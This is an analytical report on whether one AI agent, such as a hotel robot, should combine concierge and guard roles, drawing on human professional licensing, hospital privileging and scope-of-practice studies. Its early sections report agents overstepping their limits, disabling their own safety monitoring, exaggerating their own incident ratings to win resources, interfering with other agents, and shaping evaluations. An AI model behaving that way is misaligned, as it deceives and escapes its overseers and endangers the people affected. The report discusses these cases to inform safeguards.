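This counts against stacking, because a dedicated guard robot could take orders only from staff, over a channel that guests cannot use. The protection is incomplete, since people at a door will still talk to the guard and show it things. Agents also overstep without planted instructions. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with a malicious instruction and 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressure. A concierge could overstep because a worried mother begs it to stop her teenage son from leaving.

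### Acting and checking

If the owner asks the concierge to investigate thefts from luggage, it would be investigating its own work, which breaches the separation of duties. The same problem arises if it restrains a guest and then writes the only report of what happened, based on footage from its own camera.

There is evidence that AI agents can interfere with checks on themselves. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent can also undermine a check by supplying false information. In a second experiment by Kanchi, two agents each handled a security incident and competed for a limited resource that went to the more severe incident. Some agents exaggerated the severity of their own incident. Neither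 of the two defences Kanchi tried could detect this, because each agent was authorised to rate its own incident. A guard robot would be in the same position if it rated the danger a guest poses and a high rating gave it the right to use force.

A separate guard robot helps only if it is an independent check. Anthropic has run simulations across frontier models from six companies, examining failures that include agents shaping an evaluation or protecting another model against the user's instructions. Two copies of one model may also share the same blind spots, as the AI shopkeeper and its AI chief executive did in Project Vend. A different model or a human would probably be a better check than a second robot running the same model.

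### One model in many places

Hadfield and Koh note that in an economy of AI agents, individual mistakes leave market prices undistorted only if they are independent and don't lean in a particular direction. Mistakes made by copies of one model aren't independent, and the same is true when those copies work as guards.

Suppose 50 hotels each flag 1% of innocent visitors, and an innocent traveller visits all of them. If the hotels' errors are independent, the traveller has about a 40% chance of being flagged at least once, but almost no chance of being flagged at more than a few hotels. If every hotel uses the same model and it always reacts to the same features, 1% of such travellers are flagged at all 50 hotels and the rest at none. The total number of false alarms is the same in both cases, but in the second, a small group of people can hardly stay in a hotel. If the model has the kind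 of bias found in the patrol test, many of them will belong to the same ethnic group. An intruder who finds a phrase that gets past one robot can also use it at every other hotel.

However, shared errors come mainly from using the same model, not from stacking roles. Fifty purpose-built guard robots running one model would also make the same errors, and 50 concierges running different models would not. With a shared model, one correction can also fix every hotel at once. Stacking adds only the risk that one flaw could disrupt a hotel's service and security at the same time.

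### Guests who did not agree to be policed

People tell a concierge things they would not tell a guard, such as who is visiting them, when they will be out and what medicine they need from the pharmacy. Azeem and colleagues point out that a robot can learn personal details in conversation, store them and retrieve them later. If the owner adds guard work after the guests have checked in, the robot will already have information they gave to get help, and could use it to decide whom to stop.

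This objection is partly moral, and it holds even if the robot never makes a mistake. It is also practical, because guests who know the concierge polices them may stop asking it for help, which would make it less useful as a concierge. Nobody appears to have measured how strong this effect is for robots. A visible sign or a change of uniform would give people some warning, but a guest who has already paid for the week, or a cleaner who works there, can't easily go elsewhere. A separate guard robot solves more of the problem, provided it can't read the concierge's memory.

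### The case for one agent with the whole picture

Splitting the roles also has drawbacks. The concierge may remember that the man outside room 412 checked in that evening with his wife and said he always loses his key. A separate guard would see only a stranger trying a door. If the concierge's memory allowed it to clear 80% of the innocent people it would otherwise flag, false alarms in the lobby would fall from 100 to 20 a day.

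Handing over that knowledge creates another chance for error. Azeem and colleagues cite the fatal 1991 runway collision at Los Angeles airport, in which one factor was a lapse in awareness during a critical handoff of information. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that failures can emerge from interactions between AI agents. So a hotel that tests its concierge and its guard separately might miss failures that arise when they work together.

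The accident shows that a bad handover can contribute to deaths, but one accident isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. In Kanchi's incident queue experiment with software agents, each agent had enough time to finish. Yet without any safeguard against interference, one agent missed a deadline it could have met in 15 of 40 runs in one comparison and 14 of 40 in another. When software blocked the agents from touching each other's incidents, this fell to at most 1 in 40. The failures occurred because the experiment deliberately made the agents compete, which a hotel has no reason to do with its robots. The study also didn't test one agent handling both incidents, so it can't show whether splitting the work was worse than combining it.

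Handovers between machines could be less harmful than those between people. One robot can send another its full record instantly, while a tired person may forget much of it at the end of a night shift. Suppose the guard robot asks the concierge about everyone it is about to stop, and the answer arrives correctly 95% of the time. The guard would then flag 24 innocent people a day, compared with 20 for a single robot with all the context and 100 for a guard that never asks. Splitting the roles would therefore keep most of the benefit of context, provided the guard knows what to ask.

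More context does not always improve an agent's judgement. Reid and colleagues list losing track of the task over longer contexts as a weakness of language models, and a robot that remembers thousands of conversations may miss the relevant one. Passing a decision to someone else can also help. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for model, control program, reasoning effort and subject area. But this is a correlation, and the agents may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to see.

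The argument from context also conflicts with the argument from consent. The robot judges the man at room 412 better because he talked freely to a machine he took for a concierge. If a separate guard can get any information from the concierge, the hotel keeps the benefit of context but loses much of the privacy that separating the roles was meant to protect. A narrower link that tells the guard only whether someone is a guest and which room is theirs would resolve the lost-key case without revealing who visits the man or what medicine he takes.

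## How does the law limit what a human professional may do?

The law mostly controls dangerous human work by requiring a permission for each function, and it seldom stops one person from holding several. A British security guard, for example, may hold separate licences for working as a doorman, monitoring cameras and protecting celebrities. Human licensing is therefore a good model for requiring agents to hold a credential for each role, but not for banning them from combining roles. The existence of these licences doesn't show that they make the public safer.

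### Titles, practices and acts

The weakest kind of restriction limits only who may use a professional title. Ontario's *Regulated Health Professions Act* (1991) lets only members of certain professions, including physicians, dentists and optometrists, call themselves "doctor" when offering health care. Naturopaths may use the title too, but in writing they must add "naturopathic doctor" after their name. Title protection helps patients know who is treating them, but it doesn't stop anyone from doing the work. A similar rule for robots would stop a hotel from calling its robot concierge a security guard, but the robot could still guard the door.

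A stronger approach is to license a whole practice. US states typically define the practice of medicine broadly, as diagnosing and treating illness, and forbid anyone to do it without a licence. This keeps out people with no training, but the licence is so broad that state licensing law alone would not stop a dermatologist from performing heart surgery.

The third approach is to list reserved acts, which only people with a given authorisation may perform, whatever their job title. Ontario calls them controlled acts and lists 14, including cutting below the skin, setting a broken bone, giving an injection, prescribing a drug and delivering a baby. All of them carry a significant risk of harm to the public, according to *Controlled Acts, Public Domain & Authorized Acts*, guidance from the CRTO, which regulates the province's respiratory therapists. Each health profession has its own Act, which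 authorises its members to perform some of the 14. Two professions can therefore be authorised to perform the same act, and anyone may do work that involves no controlled acts, such as booking appointments.

Controlled acts are defined precisely. Telling someone that a particular disease is causing their symptoms is a controlled act if they will foreseeably rely on it, but forming an opinion about what is wrong with them is not. The law makes exceptions for emergency first aid, supervised students and some care within a household. Someone who helps another person with the routine activities of living may also give them injections.

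Because a list can miss unforeseen dangers, the Act also restricts treatment and advice that involve no controlled act. People may not treat or advise anyone about their health if serious bodily harm is a foreseeable result, unless they are professionals working within their scope of practice or one of a few exceptions applies.

### Delegation and supervision

Professionals can delegate controlled acts. For example, a doctor can lawfully have a clinic receptionist with no health licence give flu jabs, if the doctor is authorised to give injections and the delegation follows the regulations of the doctor's profession. If the person taking on the act also belongs to a health profession, the delegation must follow that profession's regulations too.

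According to CRTO, a professional cannot delegate the ordering of such a procedure, so someone with the authority to order the injection must still order it. This is a regulator's reading of the Act, not a court ruling, but the distinction between ordering a procedure and carrying it out is useful for software. When a clinic's booking program starts changing drug doses, it is doing something closer to ordering a treatment than to carrying one out.

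Supervision rules apply to workers who have their own licence but need a doctor's involvement for some or all of their work. Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with graduate training, can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs on their own authority in roughly half of US states. Other states require a collaborative agreement, a written arrangement with a doctor that may cover which drugs the nurse can prescribe, when to consult the doctor and how often the doctor reviews patients' records. The strictest states require a doctor to supervise at least part of the work.

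Physician assistants have traditionally depended more on a doctor. In many states, they may do the work that their supervising doctor does and is willing to delegate, provided they are trained for it. An assistant who moves from a skin clinic to an orthopaedic one may therefore be allowed to do different work without a new licence. The doctor rarely has to be in the room, and a phone call is often enough. Some states have loosened these rules too. North Dakota, for example, dropped its general requirement for a written agreement with a doctor in 2019.

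Supervision can also be temporary. A 2020 California law, AB 890, lets nurse practitioners with enough experience move in stages from working under procedures agreed with doctors to practising independently. Cybersecurity agencies recommend a similar phased expansion of access for AI agents, but with the deployer rather than the legislature setting the stages.

### The hospital's own check

Each institution decides which acts a licensed worker may perform on its premises, a process called privileging. A licence therefore does not entitle its holder to work in any particular hospital. In a typical US hospital, a committee of doctors checks the applicant's training, references and record, and the governing board makes the final decision.

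Hospital privileges can be narrow. In 1947 Mt. Sinai Hospital in Milwaukee allowed a doctor named Lester Salinsky to do basic orthopaedic procedures such as setting simple fractures, and two years later it refused his request to do more. Another hospital in the city let him perform orthopaedic surgery for almost two decades. In January 1973, after a report of "continued flagrant bad practices", that hospital barred him from hip surgery and required him to consult a colleague before any open operation. In both cases the limits came from the hospital rather than from his state licence.

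The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital* (1981) describes a hospital that did not check a surgeon's record. Two months after losing his hip surgery privileges, Salinsky applied to Misericordia for orthopaedic privileges. He wrote that no hospital had ever restricted his privileges, and he listed two hospitals whose administrators later testified that he had never been associated with them. Misericordia had no working credentials committee, and nobody contacted his references. Salinsky signed the approval of his own appointment, and the hospital soon made him chief of staff. In 1975, while trying to remove part of a surgical pin from James Johnson's hip, he damaged a nerve and an artery, which left Johnson's thigh muscles permanently paralysed.

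Privileging is probably the closest human equivalent to the hotel owner's decision about the robot concierge. The organisation that wants the work done decides which acts the worker may perform. Three other Milwaukee hospitals had refused or restricted Salinsky, so the check can work, but only if the organisation carries it out.

### Guards and guns

The UK licenses security work by activity. The *Private Security Industry Act 2001* makes it an offence to do licensable work without a licence. The Home Office's *Manchester Arena Inquiry Monitored Recommendations 7 and 8* (2025) lists separate licences for bodyguards, door supervisors, security guards, CCTV operators, people who hold keys, people who transport cash and, in Northern Ireland, wheel clampers. Applicants must pass a criminal record check and obtain the right qualification. Training usually costs £220 to £350, but can reach £2,000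 for bodyguards. Licences last three years, and the regulator, the Security Industry Authority, can revoke them sooner.

This scheme does not treat holding several licences as a problem. The job board UKSecurityJobs even encourages guards to collect them in *SIA Licensing*, because they open up more jobs.

The scheme also has two gaps that matter for role stacking. First, most guards need a licence only if they work under a contract to supply security services. A hotel can usually put its own unlicensed porter on guard duty, unless the work counts as door supervision, which covers places such as bars. A contractor's guard doing the same job would need a licence. The inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing found this difference between two CCTV operators working side by side and called it odd, but did not blame it for the failures that night. The government consulted on licensing more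 in-house staff until March 2026. It was still analysing the responses in June, according to the Home Office's *Licensing of contractors who carry out security services and in-house CCTV operators*.

The second gap is an exclusion for security work that is incidental to another job. A porter does not need a licence to break up an unexpected fight in the lobby. This is sensible, because people should be able to step in without first checking whether the law allows it. But an employer could then add security work to the porter's job piecemeal, by coming to rely on the porter to break up later fights. The statute limits this by excluding only responses to sudden or unexpected events, so a porter whose contractor assigns regular patrols would need a licence.

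In California, a guard who carries a gun needs a firearm card as well as a guard registration card, under the statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 7583.12*. According to the Bureau of Security and Investigative Services' *Firearms Permit FACT SHEET*, applicants for the firearm card must be at least 21, pass a background check, train in firearms and powers of arrest, and pass an assessment of their judgement, restraint and self-control. The card expires after two years. To renew it, the guard must pass four shooting tests spread over that time, each preceded by a two-hour course on using force and avoiding it.

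The permit covers only the gun calibres and types of work printed on it. Someone who is both a guard and a private investigator may carry a gun while guarding but not while investigating, unless the permit lists both. The state allows the combination, but the worker must apply to add the other licence. A human concierge at the hotel could qualify as an armed guard and keep the old job, but the permit would not authorise them to wear the gun while carrying bags. This is similar to least privilege, since the permission depends on the task as well as the person.

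### Who pays when work goes outside the permission

If an employer gives someone work they may not lawfully do, both can be guilty of an offence. The table shows the maximum penalties for controlled acts in Ontario and for security work in the UK.

| Who is at fault | Ontario | UK |
|---|---|---|
| The worker | C$25,000 fine and a year in prison; the fine doubles for repeat offences | Six months in prison and a fine |
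| The employer or supplier | C$25,000 fine, or C$50,000 for repeat offences | Five years in prison and a fine, for supplying an unlicensed operative |
| A director who allowed it | The same fines, except at public hospitals and non-profits | Directors of security firms need licences themselves |

Ontario and the UK treat ignorance differently. Ontario's offence for employers does not mention knowledge, although an employment agency commits an offence only if it knows that the job requires an unauthorised act. Under the UK's *Private Security Industry Act 2001*, a firm has a defence if it had no reasonable grounds to suspect that its guard was unlicensed, or if it took all reasonable steps to prevent unlicensed work.

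The worker can face prison in both places, so even a junior employee has a reason to refuse. But the UK reserves its longest sentence for the supplier, which makes sense because the supplier can repeat the offence with many workers.

Heavy penalties are not enough without effective enforcement. At Manchester Arena, one company used unlicensed staff to check bags, although its head of training had said this was illegal and the SIA had confirmed it. The company was still doing so on the day of the attack. The inquiry's chair took this as evidence that enforcement was ineffective.

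Injured people can also sue. In the Misericordia case, the jury put 20% of the blame on the surgeon and 80% on the hospital, and set damages at $405,000. Because Salinsky was an independent contractor, the hospital was liable for its own negligence in granting him privileges, not for an employee's mistake. Lawyers call this negligent credentialing. The court held that a hospital must take reasonable care in deciding whom it appoints and what it lets them do. It drew on *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, a 1965 Illinois case about a college football player who broke his leg and lost it after the hospital failed to review his doctor's treatment.

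Most US states whose courts have considered the claim now accept it. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted it in 2007 in *Larson v. Wasemiller*, a case about gastric bypass surgery, and counted 26 states, including Minnesota, whose courts had recognised it and two whose courts had rejected it. The Wisconsin State Law Library's *Duty of Hospital* (2024) still lists the Wisconsin decision under the state's current jury instruction.

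A Georgia court, quoted by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, compared a hospital that knowingly lets an incompetent doctor practise to a car owner who lets a reckless person drive. The car owner's wrong is called negligent entrustment. *Negligent Entrustment* quotes the standard definition from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law. People are negligent if they let someone use a thing they control when they know, or should know, that the person is likely to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk to others.

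Liability can reach beyond the owner. In *Vince v. Wilson*, decided in Vermont in 1989, Luella Wilson had only lent her grandnephew $6,300 to buy a car. A few weeks later, he drove it off a bridge after drinking and smoking marijuana. She was found liable for $950,000 to an injured passenger, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Vermont Suit Raises Liability Issue*. The same rule can apply to sellers and lenders of dangerous things, so it could matter to providers of AI agents as well as deployers.

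Entrustment is narrower in one respect, however, because the Kansas Court of Appeals' *Tran v Nguyen* (2010) requires the owner to be aware of whatever makes the driver unsafe. An owner may therefore escape liability by never having asked, which is the very failure that lost Misericordia its case. For a hotel choosing a guard, human or robot, the hospital's duty to investigate is stricter.

### What licensing assumes about the worker

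These rules rely on human workers staying much the same from year to year, having a career to lose, and having a duty to refuse unlawful work. AI agents have no career to lose and no such duty, and they stay the same only if someone keeps them that way.

A licence belongs to a particular person. The SIA checks applicants' identity and records them in a public register. The licence lasts for three years because a person who is fit to guard a door will probably still be fit a few months later. California retests its armed guards because skills fade. A software update might change an AI agent's temperament overnight, which doesn't happen to a human guard, and a new tool or a few changed lines of instruction can alter the agent almost as much. It is also unclear what an AI agent's licence would belong to, since one model may run in a thousand robots, each with its own memory and instructions.

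This problem can be partly solved. A provider could freeze a version of the agent and let a regulator test it thousands of times before anyone relied on it, which nobody can do with a human applicant. Any change to the agent would end the approval, as with the autonomy certificates that *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes. But a frozen agent would miss security fixes, so the regulator would need a fast way to approve them.

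The second assumption is that workers fear losing their livelihood. A guard who beats someone up risks prison, a fine and the end of a career. An AI agent has no savings, liberty or family to support, and the threat of losing a licence probably would not deter it as it deters a person. Revoking the licence would still prevent the agent from hurting anyone while working as a guard. But to deter harm, the law would have to penalise the deployer and the provider, as the British penalties for suppliers already do in part.

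Punishing companies can also be difficult. The Home Office complains that some security firms dissolve and reappear under new names to hide fraud. A provider could similarly relaunch a banned agent under a new name, and the regulator might not notice unless it looked at the underlying model. Salinsky also hid his record, but one phone call to his previous hospital would have revealed it.

The duty to refuse is perhaps the hardest to replace. If a clinic's manager tells a receptionist to prescribe a drug, the receptionist breaks the law by obeying. Every worker who knows the rules is therefore a check on the employer, and the regulator doesn't have to watch every clinic. The check is imperfect because workers can be ignorant, afraid or eager to please. Employers can also ignore objections. At Manchester Arena, the head of training objected, but the company carried on.

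An AI agent has no such legal duty. It may still refuse work it judges harmful, as the newer Claude models did in Kanchi's experiment, but work outside its permission may not look harmful. Providers could train agents to decline any role for which they hold no credential. However, the agent would need a reliable way to determine which credentials it held, and a deployer whose agent declined a role could switch to a model that doesn't check credentials.

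## Do scope limits and licences make the public safer?

Licensing has saved lives in at least one well-studied case, but several modern studies find that tighter limits raise prices with no measurable gain in safety or quality. The results differ partly because the studies cover different kinds of work. Limits are easier to justify when errors are rare, grave and hard for the customer to see, and restraining people fits that description much better than carrying bags does. This evidence all concerns human workers, and none of it tests a ban on combining roles.

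### Midwives and maternal deaths

The strongest evidence for licensing is about a century old. In the early 1900s, about 700 American women died for every 100,000 live births, and midwives attended roughly half of all births. Only eight states required midwives to be licensed in 1900. Over the next four decades, 22 more states and at least a dozen cities and towns introduced the requirement at different times. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) uses those differences in timing to estimate that licensing cut maternal deaths by 7–8%, or about 50 deaths for every 100,000 live births at the early rate.

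The fall in maternal deaths does not seem to be due to hygiene improving anyway in the states that passed these laws. The researchers tested this by checking whether the laws also went with fewer deaths from tetanus, or from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth. They also allowed for the quality of milk and water, using deaths from typhoid and one form of tuberculosis as a guide. Infant deaths may also have fallen, but only modestly.

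Deaths among midwives' own patients probably fell by more than the overall 7–8%. If midwives attended half of births, and their patients died as often as doctors' patients did, an overall fall of 7.5% would mean 15% fewer deaths among midwives' patients. By 1935 midwives attended only 11–13% of births, so for the same overall fall, deaths among their patients would have had to drop by more than half. That is hard to believe unless the laws also changed who attended births, so most of the benefit probably came early.

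This setting is unusually well suited to a study of licensing. Most women gave birth at home, where one doctor or midwife was solely responsible for the mother and child, so the death figures directly reflected bad care. In a modern hospital, many specialists share that responsibility. The laws also introduced regulation where there had been none, whereas most modern changes tighten or loosen existing rules.

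The history also shows why it matters who asks for a limit. Doctors campaigned against midwives and blamed them for childbed fever, an infection that caused nearly half of deaths in childbirth. But studies from the time found that mothers died more often when attended by doctors than by trained midwives. Doctors often used forceps, which could injure the mother, and carried infections from other patients. Licensing midwives seems to have helped even though the people demanding it were wrong about who was more dangerous.

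Modern midwifery laws have had a different effect. Kiser (2024) studied US births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20–30% when states licensed midwives who are not nurses. She found little evidence that this affected the health of mothers or babies. A licence can therefore widen access when it gives workers a lawful way to offer a service. But the mothers who responded most had low-risk pregnancies, so her result is weaker evidence about difficult births.

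### When nurses do doctors' work

Studies of nurse practitioners give a more mixed picture. US states differ in how much independence they allow these nurses, so economists can compare prices and outcomes under different rules. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) found that stricter rules raised the price of well-child visits, which are routine check-ups for healthy children, by 3–16%. When nurse practitioners had more independence, they earned more and doctors earned less, which suggests that the two groups compete for some of the same work.

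The researchers found no sign that stricter rules made care safer. In the working-paper version, Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2014) gave infant mortality and malpractice insurance prices as examples of the outcomes they checked. These are blunt measures, because a nurse who misses an early sign of illness at a check-up will rarely cause an infant's death and may never face a lawsuit. The study is good evidence that the limits cost money, but weaker evidence that they did nothing for safety.

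*The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) looked at harder cases. In December 2016 the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which treats former members of the US armed forces, began letting its nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision. The study covered 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 VHA emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020, in which 1,348 physicians and 156 nurse practitioners treated patients.

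The departments gave nurse practitioners younger and healthier patients, so a simple comparison of outcomes is unfair to the physicians. In the next 30 days, 0.8% of the nurse practitioners' patients had a preventable hospitalisation (an admission that good earlier care should usually avoid), compared with 1.4% of the physicians' patients.

Chan and Chen used the staff rota to separate the effect of the provider from that of the patient. Departments set their rotas months ahead, and patients do not know who will be on duty when they fall ill. When more nurse practitioners are working, a patient is more likely to see one, for reasons unrelated to how sick the patient is. The researchers therefore compared visits to the same department at similar times of the year, week and day, but with different numbers of nurse practitioners on duty.

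The result was the opposite of what the simple comparison showed. Treatment by a nurse practitioner instead of a physician lengthened the average visit by 11%, raised its cost by 7% and increased preventable hospitalisations by 20%. If about 1.3% of patients would have had a preventable hospitalisation under a physician's care, the increase is roughly one more for every 400 patients. The difference in deaths was not statistically significant, but the estimate was consistent with anything from 34 fewer to 11 more deaths per 10,000 patients.

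The gap in cost and length of stay between nurse practitioners and physicians was smaller for patients with simpler and less severe conditions. Chan and Chen estimated that if nurse practitioners treated a quarter of all emergency patients, the VHA would spend a net $129 million more a year, even though it pays them half as much as physicians. If they treated only the simplest quarter of cases, the extra cost would be about a fifth of that. This supports limiting which patients nurse practitioners treat more than it supports limiting the whole profession.

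A professional title was also a poor guide to how productive an individual was. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be more productive than a randomly chosen physician in up to 38% of cases. Within each profession, the gap between a fairly good provider (at the 75th percentile) and a fairly poor one (at the 25th) came to about $900,000 in medical spending a year, around three times the average gap between the professions. Yet in both professions, the departments gave their better providers hardly any more of the difficult cases.

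Both professions have a stake in how people read these results. The American Medical Association, which lobbies for doctors, promoted the study as a landmark in *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*. The Emergency Nurses Association's president at the time objected to its methods and said its implications played down nurses' contribution, according to *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*. The method looks sound, and Chan and Chen found similar results in a larger sample of 2.2 million visits to 110 departments.

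But the study compares two kinds of provider, so it doesn't show whether a supervision rule would have closed the gap. VHA emergency departments must always have a physician on duty, so the study can't show how nurse practitioners would do without one. It also doesn't count anyone who would have gone untreated because there were too few physicians.

Researchers have tried to measure access in states that gave nurse practitioners more freedom, and Chan and Chen describe the findings as varied. Stange (2014) found that having more nurse practitioners had little effect on access or prices. Traczynski and Udalova (2018) found that patients used more care, with some evidence of better quality, and Alexander and Schnell (2019) found better access and outcomes in mental health. In VHA primary care, Currie and Zhang (2025) found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants may do no worse than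 physicians, but most of them were working under supervision. Overall, independence looks fairly safe for routine care and riskier for diagnosing very sick patients.

### Licences outside medicine

Home repair is a useful contrast because customers can judge much of the work themselves. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied a large online platform for hiring home-improvement professionals. Their data covered more than a million customer requests posted in 2015, according to JLC's *Research*. The platform confirmed and displayed professionals' licences at varying times, so the researchers could see whether the display changed customers' choices. The display made little difference, and customers cared much more about reviews and prices.

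In the working-paper version, Farronato and colleagues also compared states and trades that license strictly with those that license more loosely. Where rules were stricter, there was less competition and prices were higher, but customers didn't give better ratings and were no more likely to use the platform again.

These results count against the idea that licences improve service. They are weaker evidence about safety, because customers can only review what they notice. A homeowner can see that the new tiles are crooked but not that the wiring behind them is a fire hazard.

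*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) estimated the overall gain or loss from licensing jobs that only some states license. Licensing raised wages but lowered employment. On average, it reduced an occupation's surplus, roughly the combined benefit to workers and customers, by 12%. Customers valued licensed workers more highly, but this made up for only 80% of the increase in price.

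Workers bore 70% of the loss, because higher pay made up for only 60% of what they had to invest in training. The Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license* points out that the estimate provides little evidence about jobs that every state licenses, such as medicine and law. The estimate also relies on what customers are willing to pay, so it would miss much of the benefit if a licence protected them from dangers they did not know about, or protected other people.

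### England's physician associates

In England, employers widened the role of physician associates faster than anyone defined it. These health workers have much less training than doctors and have worked in the National Health Service (NHS) since 2002. Their number in general practice rose from fewer than 20 in 2015 to more than 2,000 by June 2024. Hospitals employed about 100 in 2015 and more than 1,600 by March 2025. In 2023 the NHS planned to expand the workforce roughly fivefold.

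No national plan explained what the new staff were for. Some employers used them to fill gaps in doctors' rotas without allowing for their shorter training or checking that supervisors had the time and skill to oversee them. This was piecemeal addition, with a hospital in the position of the hotel owner. The job title was also a problem, because the NHS had changed it from "assistant" to "associate" in 2014, and some patients thought they were seeing a doctor. Relatives of patients who died said they would have sought more help if they had known that no doctor was involved.

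After years of argument about the role, the government asked Professor Gillian Leng to review it in November 2024. *The Leng review* (2025) found no convincing case for either abolishing the role or leaving it unchanged. Her team assessed 608 records and selected 24 core studies on the safety and effectiveness of this role and a similar one in anaesthesia. None was a randomised trial, and many involved only a few associates or a single site.

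The evidence on safety in general practice was particularly thin. The team found only two published studies, both from before the pandemic. One rated associates' consultations appropriate more often than GPs', while the other rated them lower in quality. In hospitals, coroners named associates more often than expected in reports meant to prevent future deaths, but associates were involved in fewer "never events", the serious incidents that hospitals should always be able to prevent.

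Together, the studies suggested that associates performed about as well as doctors in their first two years after medical school. Leng warned against concluding that associates could safely replace those doctors, because the associates in the studies were supervised. Doctors told her team that supervisors regularly caught potential mistakes. Supervision may therefore partly explain an associate's good record.

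Leng also surveyed 8,558 NHS staff. Of the doctors who had recently worked with associates, only 29% in general practice and 14% in hospitals thought it appropriate for associates to diagnose illness. Doctors have relevant expertise, but they also have a stake in the answer, since many were competing for scarce training posts while the NHS hired associates.

Leng based her 18 recommendations partly on judgement because there was so little evidence. The most important was that associates should see "undifferentiated" patients, people with new symptoms whom nobody has yet assessed, only under clearly defined national protocols. NHS England (2025) noted in its guidance to employers that safety concerns were almost always about diagnosis and the choice of first treatment. Leng also wanted to bring back the title "assistant", introduce distinctive clothing and badges, and give each associate a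 named doctor as supervisor. New associates would spend at least two years in hospitals before working in general practice.

She supported letting associates take on more work, perhaps including prescribing, if they completed formal training and earned a credential for it. She also recommended that safety systems record which kinds of staff were involved in each incident, because the lack of such records had made it hard to compare the different kinds of staff.

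The government accepted all of the recommendations, according to Pharmacy Business' *Panel defines role of physician associates anaesthesia associates to enhance patient safety*, but has been slow to carry them out. In April 2026 the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, complained that most had not been carried out and that England still had no national scope of practice for associates. By then the government was consulting on a law to change and protect associates' title, according to Pulse's *BMA criticises slow Leng implementation and calls for immediate PA scope restrictions* (2026). In September a High Court judge was deciding whether a legal challenge to the reforms could go ahead, according to Fitness to Practise News' *High Court considers challenge to implementation of Leng Review* (2026).

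Leng's draft protocol, published in October 2026, would let associates see undifferentiated patients if they worked in a team led by a consultant (a senior specialist) and a doctor made the final diagnosis (Pye, 2026, *BMA criticises proposals for PAs to see some undifferentiated patients*). This would apply in hospitals and emergency departments, and to limited groups of patients in general practice. One supervisor could oversee up to three associates, according to DAUK (2026), a doctors' association that opposes the draft. Its co-chair, Matt Kneale, fears that the exception will make the rule ineffective, because nobody can tell at the front desk which minor complaints are caused by serious disease.

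The Royal College of Radiologists has taken a stricter line. Its draft guidance would stop associates from seeing undifferentiated patients, prescribing medicines or planning radiotherapy, and would give them no role in diagnostic radiology (Waters, 2026, *PAs' work in radiology defined in draft guidance by college*). The main limit on the role, Leng's protocol, remains unsettled almost a year and a half after the review. On 4 December the government was still consulting on it and had approached 84 organisations, which it would not name, according to Pye (2026), in *PA consultation 'lacks transparency' as stakeholders remain unpublished, says BMA*.

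The Medical Council of New Zealand, by contrast, consulted on and approved scopes of practice and supervision before registration for physician associates was due to open in October 2026, according to its *Regulation of physician associates (PAs)*. It is too early to know whether this has made patients safer, but employers there at least have a definition to work from.

### Where limits have the better case

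The next table compares four kinds of work. The middle columns are rough judgements about typical errors, not measurements.

| Work | What a typical serious error does | Can the customer spot it in time? | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending births, 1900–1940 | Kills the mother | Rarely | Licensing cut deaths by 7–8% (Anderson and colleagues) |
| Emergency care | Leaves a serious illness untreated | Rarely | Patients did better with physicians, above all in preventable hospitalisations (Chan and Chen) |
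| Children's check-ups | Delays a diagnosis | Sometimes | Strict rules raised prices by 3–16%, with no visible safety gain (Kleiner and colleagues) |
| Home improvement | Wastes money | Usually | Strict licensing went with higher prices but not higher ratings (Farronato and colleagues) |

The pattern makes sense. A licence adds little when customers can see bad work, because they can complain, leave a poor review or hire someone else. When they can't see the danger until it kills someone, they need somebody else to check the worker first. But four studies are not enough to prove this. The midwifery laws were also the only ones in the table that introduced licensing where there had been none, which may explain their success just as well as the gravity of the errors does.

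Rare errors are also the hardest to study. Suppose a limit halves the rate of fatal errors, from 2 to 1 per 100,000 encounters. Researchers would need about 2.4 million encounters with the limit and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even Chan and Chen's study covered only 1.1 million. A study that finds no effect on deaths may therefore have missed a real one, and the risk of missing it is greatest where the case for limits is strongest.

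When regulators can't measure a limit's benefit, they shouldn't assume there is one, but they can work out how large it would have to be to justify the cost. If a limit adds £5 to the cost of each encounter and prevents one death per 100,000 encounters, it costs £500,000 per life saved, which many safety regulators would accept. If it prevents one death per 10 million encounters, it costs £50 million per life saved, and the money would probably save more people elsewhere.

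### What carries over to AI agents

The price figures apply least to AI agents. Limits on nurses and midwives raise prices partly because training another doctor takes years, so customers compete for the time of the few people allowed to do the work. Once an AI agent is approved for a role, its provider can copy the software as often as it likes, and only the robots take time to build. The 12% loss that Kleiner and Soltas found doesn't apply either, since most of it fell on workers who spent time and money on training.

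A credential for AI agents would have different drawbacks. Testing is largely a fixed expense, so a £1 million approval process would add £100 to the cost of each robot if the provider sold 10,000, but £20,000 if it sold 50. This would favour large providers and common jobs. With little competition, a few approved companies could then charge high prices, which would bring back the problem that Farronato and colleagues found. Slow approval could also keep useful agents away from people who need them.

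The argument about hidden errors also applies well to guarding, and is probably stronger there than in medicine. A doctor is at least trying to help the patient. When a robot guards a hotel, the hotel is the customer, and the person the robot wrongly restrains may be a passer-by with no say in which robot the hotel buys. The hotel might be very happy with a guard that keeps thefts down but occasionally uses force on innocent visitors. Customer ratings would not reveal the problem, so the market protects people less here than in home repair.

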